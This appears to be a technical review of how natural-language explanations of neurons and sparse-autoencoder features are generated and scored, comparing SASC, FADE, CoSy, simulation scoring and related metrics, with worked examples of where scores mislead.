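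GPT-4 had a success rate of 0.89 on these functions when it received ten sample words, two of them associated with the function, along with the function's responses. The rate fell to 0.56 when it had to generate its own test words, partly because language models tend to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnids. This supports SASC's approach of searching a large corpus before asking for an explanation.

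The 0.89 is not directly comparable with SASC's 88%, because Schwettmann and colleagues graded differently. A second language model read each description and chose which of three words the function would respond to, so guessing would score 0.33. They preferred this to comparing descriptions directly because GPT-4 judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same answer. Their method can still give partial credit for an incomplete description. If half the test words for a two-concept function came from each concept, a description that named only one concept would score about 0.67, assuming the grader guessed on the rest.

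Some of the functions have exceptions. One returns a country's capital, except for countries in one region, where it returns "undefined". Descriptions of these functions almost always missed the exception, yet they scored slightly higher than descriptions of functions without exceptions, because only two of the ten test items came from the exceptional region. Schwettmann and colleagues regard success on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for explaining real models. Across the benchmark's artificial functions, including the numerical and string ones, the best agent that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% adequately.

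## Tests on units inside language models

The units of a real network have no key phrase to recover, so Singh and colleagues used two indirect checks when they applied SASC to BERT, a 2018 model. They tested whether SASC's explanations scored as well as explanations written by people, and whether they made sense of the units that were useful to a text classifier.

Singh and colleagues explained learned directions in BERT rather than single neurons. BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers at every layer. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues found 1,500 directions, called transformer factors, whose weighted sums approximate these lists. To make a text module, Singh and colleagues averaged the lists for all the tokens in a text and calculated how much of a given factor the average contained. The factors are the same at all 13 layers but their amounts differ, so each factor gives one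 module per layer, for a total of 19,500 possible modules.

The mean explanation score was 1.77, compared with 1.27 for the voxel models. Scores fell with depth, and in the final layers they were about as low as the voxel scores. Deeper units may be harder to describe in words. Deeper layers also draw on more of the surrounding text, and a trigram provides almost no context, so the method may account for some of the decline.

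### Comparison with human labels

Yun and colleagues had labeled some of the factors by hand, so Singh and colleagues could compare 31 pairs of explanations. SASC's explanation scored higher than the human label in 19 pairs (61%), and the mean scores were 1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for the human labels. Singh and colleagues conclude that SASC's explanations can be similar in quality to human ones.

The evidence for this is thin. A fair coin flipped 31 times would land heads 19 or more times about one time in seven, and the pairs are not independent, since several involve the same factor at different layers. The difference in means depends on two SASC scores, 11.19 and 9.83. Without those two pairs, SASC averages 0.99 and the human labels 1.11. The medians are 0.47 and 0.19, so a typical explanation from either source raised the response only slightly.

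The comparison also favors SASC because SASC chose its explanations using the same score, while the human annotators did not. This can raise SASC's result by about 0.5, which is most of the gap between its 1.6 and the annotators' 1.0.

Some of the human labels were also a poor fit for the prompt. Twelve of the 31 scored below zero, including "Past tense" and "Repetitive structure detector". A helper model asked to write phrases similar to the concept of a repetitive structure detector will probably write about detectors instead of writing repetitive text.

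The two very large scores are odd. For one factor, the human label was the noun "mind" (0.77) and SASC's explanation was about thinking and remembering (11.19). Such similar descriptions should not differ by ten standard deviations unless the factor is rarely active and the result depended on whether a few phrases contained the right word. For the other factor, the human label was a series of nouns (−0.83), while SASC returned "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology" (9.83), which itself contains a series of nouns. If the helper wrote lists to match that explanation, the high score is evidence for the human label.

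### Are the explanations useful?

For the second check, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the amounts of every factor at every layer. They then judged by hand whether the explanation for each of the 25 modules with the largest coefficients was relevant to the task.

| Task | Relevant among top 10 | Relevant among top 25 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 100% | 96% | 81% |
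| Film reviews, positive or negative | 80% | 44% | 84% |
| Emotions in tweets | 50% | 35% | 75% |

The share is higher among the largest coefficients, as expected if the explanations are informative. The 96% for news is less impressive than it looks. In the one news classifier whose modules Singh and colleagues list, the 25 modules come from only 13 factors, and ten of them are the same factor at ten different layers, nearly always explained as sports teams.

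The grading was also generous. The top ten modules were all judged relevant to sorting the news in every run, so the tenth on that list, explained as "activity or process", must have counted as relevant. The news categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) are so broad that many explanations would seem relevant by chance. The share of randomly chosen factors judged relevant would be a useful baseline.

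The largest coefficient in the listed emotion classifier belongs to a factor explained as "types of road interchanges". The classifier may have picked up an accidental correlation, or the factor may respond to something quite different in tweets than in Wikipedia, the source of SASC's n-grams.

### How the corpus changes the explanation

Earlier work on BERT makes the second possibility plausible. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

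Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, using four corpora with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

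The result for random directions is the most troubling, because there is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbors and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the far end of a direction falls in a different cluster for each corpus. The annotators were also part of the problem. They differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns, and one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

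BERT does have directions with a more stable meaning. For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. But such directions are hard to find by reading the top sentences, because those sentences usually share other things too.

Testing with synthetic text might not expose the illusion. Neuron 221 responds to questions about the meaning of songs, so text written from that explanation would probably score well. Text written from the explanations based on Wikipedia or novels might too. A random direction could also pass this test.

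Using a mixed corpus reduces the risk of the illusion somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studies, because their top texts come from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. It adds that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Random controls address the problem more directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that treats every description as a hypothesis, lists tests that randomize parts of the network and tests of whether a description fits unrelated units equally well.

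### Features of sparse autoencoders

The survey's subject, the sparse autoencoder, has largely taken over the role that transformer factors played in the SASC study. For a list of activations x, it calculates the amounts of all its features in a single step:

f = σ(Wₑ(x − b₁) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f holds one number per feature, σ is a function that sets many of these numbers to zero, and x̂ is x rebuilt from the features. The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets. Training commonly minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalizes errors in x̂ and the second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one concept, which would suit a method that returns one phrase.

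The public website Neuronpedia publishes many of these features with automatically written descriptions. Since 2025, several groups have tested such descriptions with synthetic text, mostly on small open models.

### Four measures of a description

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score leaves out too much, so they grade each description on four measures, each with a maximum of 1. Only one of these, clarity, involves testing the unit on synthetic text.

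| Measure | Text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Text written from the description, and ordinary text | How reliably the written text activates the unit more |
| Responsiveness | Ordinary text, rated by a language model | How reliably text that matches the description activates the unit more than text that does not |
| Purity | The same rated text | Whether strong activation is exclusive to matching text |
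| Faithfulness | The network's own output | Whether altering the unit makes the network write more about the concept |

Puri and colleagues calculate clarity by pairing every synthetic text with every ordinary text and finding the share of pairs, p, in which the synthetic text produces the higher activation. Clarity is |2p − 1|, so if p is 0.9, clarity is 0.8.

Clarity is the closest of the four to SASC's score, but it ignores the size of the responses. With SASC, an explanation of a rarely active module can score above 3 when only one of ten matching phrases activates the module. The synthetic text then wins about 10% of pairs and ties nearly all the others, so if a tie counts as half a win, p is 0.55 and clarity is only 0.1. The clarity score is a much better summary of this explanation, since nine of the ten phrases failed to activate the module.

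SASC's helper model writes the unrelated text used as a baseline, while Puri and colleagues sample theirs from a corpus, because a model that has to avoid a subject may write unnaturally. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a description can also score well when the text it describes lowers a unit's activation.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on ordinary text. A language model first rates about 500 excerpts as clearly matching the description, partly matching it or not matching it, and Puri and colleagues discard the partial matches. Purity is the average precision on the remaining excerpts, which falls when unrelated text is among the strongest activators. Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of the network's continuations that express the concept with the unit switched off and R is the highest share that any change to the unit produced. A rise from 10%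 to 25% gives a faithfulness of 0.17. Puri and colleagues measure faithfulness only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

They tested 1,000 units at a time, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They took some descriptions of the units from Neuronpedia and wrote others with their own version of the usual method, which summarizes the text that activates a unit most strongly.

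| Units | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

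The features had higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity when the same method described both. Puri and colleagues think that features respond to narrower concepts, which are harder to describe precisely enough to activate the features. The larger autoencoder probably divides concepts even more finely, which would explain its lower scores. The faithfulness column does not compare neurons and features fairly, because Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's current activation but set a feature's activation to a multiple of the highest value they had seen.

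Depth had a less regular effect than in BERT. Clarity for neurons was 0.60 at layer 3, 0.44 at layer 12, 0.67 at layer 20 and 0.59 at layer 25. When Puri and colleagues read the top texts of 50 units from layer 12, they found that many of the units were polysemantic. Clarity also depended on the model that wrote the descriptions. For autoencoder features, it was 0.39 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.61 with GPT-4o.

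### Where the measures disagree

One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", and its description is "belt". A language model given only this description will write about clothing, so clarity is low. Ordinary text that contains the expression also contains the word, so responsiveness and purity stay high. This pattern is common among autoencoder features. A low score on synthetic text can therefore come from a description that is nearly correct but too broad.

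Synthetic text does not reveal the opposite error, in which a description covers only part of what a unit responds to. A neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to certain names, to the word "is" in some contexts and to some patterns in computer code. The organization Transluce had described it as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". This description had high clarity and responsiveness, since names like these do activate the neuron, but its purity was close to zero. Transluce's own score, based on how well a description predicts activation, was a respectable 0.77. Puri and colleagues' description, also incomplete because it mentions only the word "is", had lower clarity but much higher purity.

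Puri and colleagues also described features by listing the ten words that each one most promotes in the network's output, which can differ from the text that activates the feature. These lists had the highest faithfulness of the four methods they compared (0.29, against 0.21 for the others) but the lowest clarity (0.38).

Their experiments also produced a recent case of corpus dependence. They had split their corpus into separate sentences, which removed the line breaks. One feature responds to line breaks, so the texts that supposedly activated it most were unrelated sentences, and the resulting description was "mathematical expressions and numbers". Neuronpedia's corpus contained line breaks and the site displayed the right activations, but its description, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong.

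### Training on the result of the test

*SAEExplainer* uses synthetic text to train the model that writes the descriptions. For each feature, the model writes several candidate descriptions, and a second model writes texts from each one. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The model is then trained to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored lower. After two rounds, the model was tested on features not used in training.

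The main measure was how often text written from a description triggered the feature. Across six layers of three open models, the rate was 16–38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 19–56% for descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 27–58% for the trained model's. The trained model did best at every layer, as expected, because the measure is close to its training score. Its advantage was less consistent on other measures. Text written from even the best descriptions failed to trigger the feature about half the time.

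Some of the failed explanations sound reasonable. GPT-5 described one feature as responding to "third-person singular present-tense verbs", but a sentence full of such verbs produced no activation. *SAEExplainer* described the same feature as responding to film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles produced an activation of 12.4. The highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature was 3.0, so even the top texts in a large corpus can activate a feature far below its maximum.

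The training also made descriptions more distinctive. Neuronpedia often gave similar descriptions to features with very different directions, such as "technical terms related to web development" for one and "technical terms related to databases" for another. In a sample of 2,000 features, the rate of such overlap was 15.9% for Neuronpedia and 3.7% for the trained model. SASC's score would barely reflect this improvement, because text matching either vague description would still activate its feature much more than unrelated text.

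*Less is Enough* (2026) uses the same steps, but to produce training data for other models. A language model summarizes the text that activates a feature and writes new examples to match.

### A structured language for descriptions

Vague wording is one reason descriptions fail. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove it by replacing free phrases with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word in all its forms, and a "field" matches anything in a category. Writers can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.". The language can express word order, which SASC's trigrams capture poorly.

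On features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the structured descriptions had about the same clarity as the better of two methods that use ordinary English (0.68 against 0.70 for GPT-2). Their purity was clearly lower, at 0.66 against 0.78 for GPT-2 and by a wider margin for Gemma, though Boggust and colleagues call the overall performance "on par". Some of the gap in purity may be due to the grading model, which was given only a brief explanation of the structured language and sometimes misinterpreted it.

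The structured descriptions were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for the better English method. The structured method was also more repeatable. Given different samples of a feature's top texts, it returned an identical description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the two English methods.

Boggust and colleagues also had 24 AI experts write the test text. For each description, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The explanation and its test had different writers, and a near miss is a much harder comparison than SASC's unrelated text. For nine of the 12 features, the gap in activation between the best matching phrase and the near miss was at least as large with the structured description. One participant who read that a feature concerned hours in the "p.m." format wrote about evenings but left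 out "p.m." The structured description made that mistake hard to make.

Brevity sometimes made the structured descriptions less effective. For a feature that responds to days of the week within sentences, the structured description led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. All 12 features had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study measures how well people understand a good description. For highly polysemantic features, the structured language tends to produce a long, incoherent list of alternatives.

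### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* writes several descriptions of a polysemantic neuron. A language model drafts explanations from the texts that activate the neuron most, and another call splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates when the # symbol appears in a comment". The method groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. It then rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and selects the candidate that best predicts the neuron's activation.

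Across 12 layers of three open models, neurons received between 2.2 and 5.5 descriptions on average. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 at every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66. This supports the use of feedback, but the method was compared only with the same method without the rewriting, so the result doesn't establish that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one good description would.

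The number of descriptions is also a doubtful measure of how many concepts a neuron responds to, because the method groups sentences from the drafts, not the activating texts. *NeuronScope* gives a full example of a Llama neuron with six final descriptions, all about computer code. Two of them describe the start of a comment. One draft described a strong response to words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six covers calculation. Test text written separately for each condition, including the discarded ones, could help show whether the draft was wrong or the grouping lost a real response.

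## Which errors a synthetic-text score can detect

Most wrong explanations are either too broad or too narrow. "Animals" is too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, and "black cats" is too narrow for a unit that responds to all cats. SASC's score usually falls when an explanation is too broad, but an explanation can leave out half of what a unit responds to without lowering the score.

The main evidence comes from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which puts the evaluation methods of 19 studies, including SASC, into one framework. Each method compares a unit's activations on a set of inputs with labels for the same inputs. A label is 1 if the input matches the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The methods differ mainly in where the labels come from and in the metric, the formula used for the comparison.

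In the framework, SASC's metric counts as a close variant of the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the unit's mean activation on inputs labeled 1 minus its mean activation on inputs labeled 0. SASC also divides by σ_f, but σ_f is the same for every explanation of a given module, so dividing by it can't change which explanation scores highest.

### Damaging correct labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 metrics by starting with the correct labels for a unit and damaging them in two ways:

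- **Missing labels:** each 1 becomes a 0 with a probability of one half. The result resembles an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** randomly chosen 0s become 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before. The result resembles an explanation that is too broad.

A reliable metric should fall in both cases. The paper scales each metric to a range of 0 to 1 and measures the share of units for which it falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if that share is above 90% in both checks, for both real and simulated units. The real units come from vision and language models, and include neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that each predict one common token.

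| Metric | What it measures | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating inputs that the explanation covers | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of matching inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| MAD | Mean activation on matching inputs minus the mean on the rest | 60% | 99% |
| Inverse AUC | How often a matching input activates the unit more than a non-matching one | 53% | 100% |
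| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Inputs that match and activate, as a share of those that do either | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | Average precision across different levels of recall | 96% | 99% |
| Correlation | How closely activations and labels rise and fall together | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the two lists | 99% | 99% |

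Of the 14 metrics that the paper tested, only the last five in the table pass. Correlation passes only if researchers sample the inputs at random instead of oversampling those that activate the unit most. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations ruined cosine similarity's performance in one experiment, even though it doesn't change which inputs excite the unit most, so the paper recommends correlation instead. It describes passing as a minimum requirement, since a metric could pass both checks and still be poor in other ways.

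Two of the eight groups of units raise MAD's overall figure to 60%. They came from a dataset of bird photographs in which every concept appears in at least 5% of the images, and MAD fell for about 96% of their units. In the other six groups, including both GPT-2 models, it fell for only 45–50%, which is no better than chance. Removing labels at random moves the mean of the remaining inputs slightly up or down, and MAD rises or falls with it.

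Removing more labels didn't help. When the paper removed two-thirds of the labels in one vision model, MAD fell for 51% of units. The result was similar when the paper repeated the check with real subcategories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, instead of removing labels at random. MAD then fell for 52% of units.

### Why rarely active units are the problem

Suppose a unit outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the explanation is correct. The matching inputs average 1, the others average 0, and MAD is 1. If half of the inputs labeled 1 are relabeled 0, those still labeled 1 continue to average 1. The relabeled inputs make up about 0.5% of the group labeled 0, so they raise its average to only about 0.005. MAD therefore falls to about 0.995, even though the explanation now covers half of the inputs it should.

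For a unit that is active on 0.1% of inputs, MAD falls only to about 0.9995. In the paper's simulations, MAD passed the missing-labels check for units active on 1% of inputs or more and failed it for those active on 0.1% or less. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to be active rarely, so many could fall in the range where MAD fails.

Labeling extra inputs as 1 has a large effect no matter how rare the concept is. If the number of 1s doubles, half of the matching group consists of inputs that don't activate the unit, so the group's average activation drops from 1 to 0.5.

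### What generated text leaves unlabeled

Methods that generate their own test texts have missing labels from the start, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. These methods label a text 1 if a model wrote it from the explanation and 0 otherwise. When the texts labeled 0 come from a corpus, as in Puri and colleagues' clarity measure, some will match the explanation anyway. A corpus used to test "food preparation" might contain a recipe, which would get a 0.

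If a recipe isn't labeled as one, F1 would penalize a correct explanation, because the unit responds to a text that supposedly doesn't match. MAD would hardly change, which makes it a sensible choice when labels are incomplete. But MAD can't distinguish an unlabeled recipe from a text that the explanation fails to cover, so it also barely penalizes explanations that are too narrow.

SASC's labels are probably more accurate, because its helper model is meant to avoid the concept when writing the unrelated text. But the twenty phrases are unlikely to include any that activate the unit without matching the explanation, and such phrases are needed to show that the explanation is incomplete.

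The paper illustrates narrow and broad explanations with a unit that responds to pets. A version of that example for SASC could use a unit that outputs 1 for any text about dogs or cats and 0 for everything else. It assumes that 1% of the corpus activates the unit, split equally between dogs and cats, which makes σ_f about 0.0995. It also assumes that none of the unrelated phrases activates the unit, and that three of the ten phrases about animals mention a dog or a cat.

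| Explanation | Matching phrases that activate the unit | Share of activating text covered | SASC score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pets | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| dogs | 10 of 10 | 50% | 10.1 | 0.67 |
| animals | 3 of 10 | 100% | 3.0 | 0.46 |

SASC's score easily rules out "animals" but can't distinguish "dogs" from "pets". If one of the phrases about pets were about a goldfish, "pets" would score 9.0 and SASC would return "dogs". Broader explanations make the helper more likely to write something that the unit doesn't respond to, so choosing the highest score favors narrow explanations.

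Text about dogs activates the unit as much as any text can, so "dogs" is still an acceptable description of the unit's strongest responses. It is wrong only as a description of everything the unit responds to.

Other common errors also make an explanation too narrow or too broad. An explanation that names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts is too narrow. "Birds" is too broad for a unit that responds only to birds in flight, and text about birds in a nest would lower the explanation's score. An explanation based on a coincidence in the top n-grams is usually too broad, because the unit doesn't respond to much of the text that matches the explanation.

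### Proposed remedies

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests using generated text only to measure precision, measuring recall on ordinary text labeled by a language model or by people, and combining the two into F1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* already did this with a language model. Measuring recall takes fairly few labels, because only the texts that activate the unit need them.

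A second suggestion is to have a model label every text, generated or not, instead of assuming that only the generated text matches. The model could then label the recipe in the corpus as a match, although its labels would be only as accurate as the model.

The paper also tried combining metrics that have opposite weaknesses. When labels were missing, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC fell for 96% of units in one vision model and 89% in another. With extra labels, it fell for nearly all units. However, these experiments used complete labels. On generated text without complete labels, a combined metric would penalize correct explanations, as F1 does.

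Near misses like those that participants wrote for Boggust and colleagues might be easier to add to SASC. For example, "A cat asleep on the sofa" is a near miss for "dogs". If it activated the unit, that would show the explanation was too narrow. Near misses wouldn't reveal a second, unrelated meaning, though, because nobody would think of an argument about money as a near miss for "cooking".

### Why scores from different modules are not comparable

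A score of 3 can be excellent for one module and poor for another. The derivation below follows from Singh and colleagues' definition of the score, though they don't give it themselves. Suppose a module outputs 1 on a fraction p of the texts in the corpus and 0 on the rest.

1. The module's mean response is p. Its mean squared response is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0.
2. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, p − p², or p(1 − p). So σ_f = √(p(1 − p)).
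3. With a perfect explanation, every matching text returns 1 and every unrelated text returns 0, so the difference in means is 1.

score of a perfect explanation = 1/√(p(1 − p))

The score therefore depends on how rarely the module is active. The last column below shows how many matching phrases out of ten must activate the module for a score of at least 1, if no unrelated phrase activates it.

| Share of texts that activate the module | Score of a perfect explanation | Phrases needed for a score of 1 |
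|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5 |

An explanation that works for three phrases in ten scores 3.0 on a module active 1% of the time, which is higher than a perfect explanation scores on a module active 25% of the time. The cutoff of 1 that Singh and colleagues used is likewise stricter for some modules than for others, as the last column shows.

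The score also depends on how the responses are distributed. A voxel model returns graded predictions instead of zeros and ones. If these predictions follow a normal distribution, and the matching text produces predictions as high as those for the top 1% of the corpus, the score is about 2.7. The on/off module active on 1% of texts gets 10.1 for an equally good explanation. BERT's higher mean score is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are better than those for the voxel models.

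For an on/off module, multiplying the score by σ_f gives the share of matching phrases that activated the module minus the share of unrelated phrases that did. This difference means the same thing for every on/off module. Graded modules have no equally simple correction.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* has some evidence that this matters in practice. It scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation and measured how well the correct pairings outranked the incorrect ones across all units, where 1 is perfect. On 1,000 neurons that each detect one class of image, MAD achieved 0.999. After the paper added 400 units for broader categories and included those categories' names among the candidate explanations, MAD fell to 0.19, while correlation fell only to 0.94.

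Part of the collapse must come from the bias toward narrow explanations, since a unit that responds to all dogs would also score well if its explanation named only one breed. But precision has the same bias and fell only to 0.86. One difference is that precision uses only whether an activation is among a unit's highest, whereas MAD keeps each unit's own scale. The paper's version of MAD doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the 0.19 figure can't be applied directly to SASC.

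### Scoring rules for synthetic images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of test to image networks. It generates 50 pictures from a neuron's explanation and compares the neuron's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs. One score is the share of picture–photograph pairs in which the picture produces the higher activation, which is the inverse AUC in the table of metrics. The other is MAD divided by the standard deviation of the responses to the photographs, which is very close to SASC's score.

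Kopf and colleagues checked these scores on output neurons from four image classifiers, where the correct explanation is the name of the class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones (chance is 0.5). MAD was close to zero for random names. For correct names, it averaged 6.5 in one network and 13.1 in another. The names were equally correct in both, so the twofold difference comes from the networks, as expected from the derivation.

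In the same study, unlabeled matches had little effect on MAD. Some of the photographs were of the correct class, and these were in effect labeled 0. Removing them raised the average MAD in the first network only from 6.5 to 6.6.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) leaves photographs out of the score. A language model proposes a label for a neuron, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. For ten rounds, the language model uses the scores so far to propose another label, and then it tries to summarize the best labels in a final one. *LINE* uses the plain average because the other scores need photographs for comparison, and because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't separate a good label from a better one.

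Leaving out the photographs doesn't affect the choice among labels for one neuron. CoSy would subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation for every label, so the order would stay the same. SASC, by contrast, uses different unrelated text for each candidate, which adds noise to the comparison. Without the photographs, though, CoSy's score would be a plain average, which is useless for comparing neurons and can't show that a neuron responds strongly to almost any picture.

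LINE returns the label with the highest score, a rule that also favors narrow labels. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72), found "weightlifting" (1.46), and ended with the summary "table-based exercise" (0.66). LINE therefore returned "weightlifting", which doesn't explain why the neuron responded to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the summary captures the broader theme better. They acknowledge that the search tends to pursue one theme and neglect others that a polysemantic neuron might respond to.

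CoSy's metrics don't pass both label checks, so a further test used real photographs. It measures how strongly a neuron's activation on each photograph correlates with the photograph's similarity to the label, as judged by a separate model. Searching for better labels raised the average MAD from 3.01, for the best label in the starting vocabulary, to 3.71, but raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On one network, a rival method had a clearly lower MAD than LINE (2.74 against 4.27) but a higher correlation (0.057 against 0.036). All these correlations are very low, so the labels predict little of a neuron's response to ordinary photographs.

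Some of LINE's success on synthetic images may also come from using the same image generator as the CoSy test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its MAD fell from 3.71 to 3.41, but the correlation barely changed.

### Broad explanations and rare concepts

Synthetic tests are good at rejecting themes invented by a helper model, as the near-zero scores for random class names show. They are also good at rejecting broad explanations if the generated material is varied enough. But when Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and every broader category above them, up to "entity", the pictures for broader categories were no more varied than those for specific ones.

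A helper model that writes text could have the same limitation. If eight of its ten phrases about animals were about dogs and cats, "animals" would score 8.0 on the pets unit instead of 3.0, and the error would be much easier to miss. This is a realistic concern because GPT-4 chose simple test words for Schwettmann and colleagues. A prompt that requires varied text, like the one in *SAEExplainer*, should make the test stricter.

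Generated text can also test concepts that rarely appear in a corpus. Correlation and F1 require ordinary text that matches the explanation. If a concept appears in one text out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a researcher would have to label about a million texts to find ten examples. A helper model can write ten in one request. If none of them activates the unit, the researcher has good reason to reword or discard the explanation.

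## How well explanations predict responses to ordinary text

A good explanation should also predict which words in ordinary text will activate a unit. Someone who knows that a unit responds to food preparation should be able to read a page of ordinary prose and mark those words. Ordinary prose can contain things that activate the unit but that the explanation doesn't mention, so this test can show that an explanation is too narrow, which text written from the explanation rarely does.

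### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues automated this test in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an explanation from text that activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the explanation and some excerpts, without the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, with the tokens from all the excerpts pooled.

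Correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions that are all half the right size can still score 1. Predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior. They warned that even these explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only correlations.

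Simulation is still the most common automated test of such descriptions, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used it to grade models trained to describe features of Llama 3.1. The survey's main objection is that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns.

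### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 OpenAI explanations chosen at random from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) that scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the audit had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. Precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. To measure recall, the audit searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the explanation covered it. A manual check found that more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

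Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. About a third of the text that matched an explanation failed to activate its neuron, and the explanation missed half of the text that did. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not to one about shopping on Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were still informative, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.

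An explanation's F1 had almost no relation to its original score (a correlation of −0.1), so a researcher gains nothing by preferring an explanation that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.85. But all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so an explanation scoring 0.3 may still be worse than one scoring 0.9.

The audit counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues made a claim only about the strongest activations. An explanation could be right about those and still have low recall. But even a faint response to a matching sentence counts as a success, which makes high precision easier to achieve, so the precision of 0.64 is the more damaging result.

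Concepts might also be spread over several neurons. The audit tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the activations of neurons with similar explanations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69 after the same fitting, so most of that performance came from the fitting, not the explanations.

### What top and random excerpts hide

An explanation can score above 0.8 even when a third of the text that matches it doesn't activate the neuron. According to the audit, this is because Bills and colleagues computed each score from only ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random.

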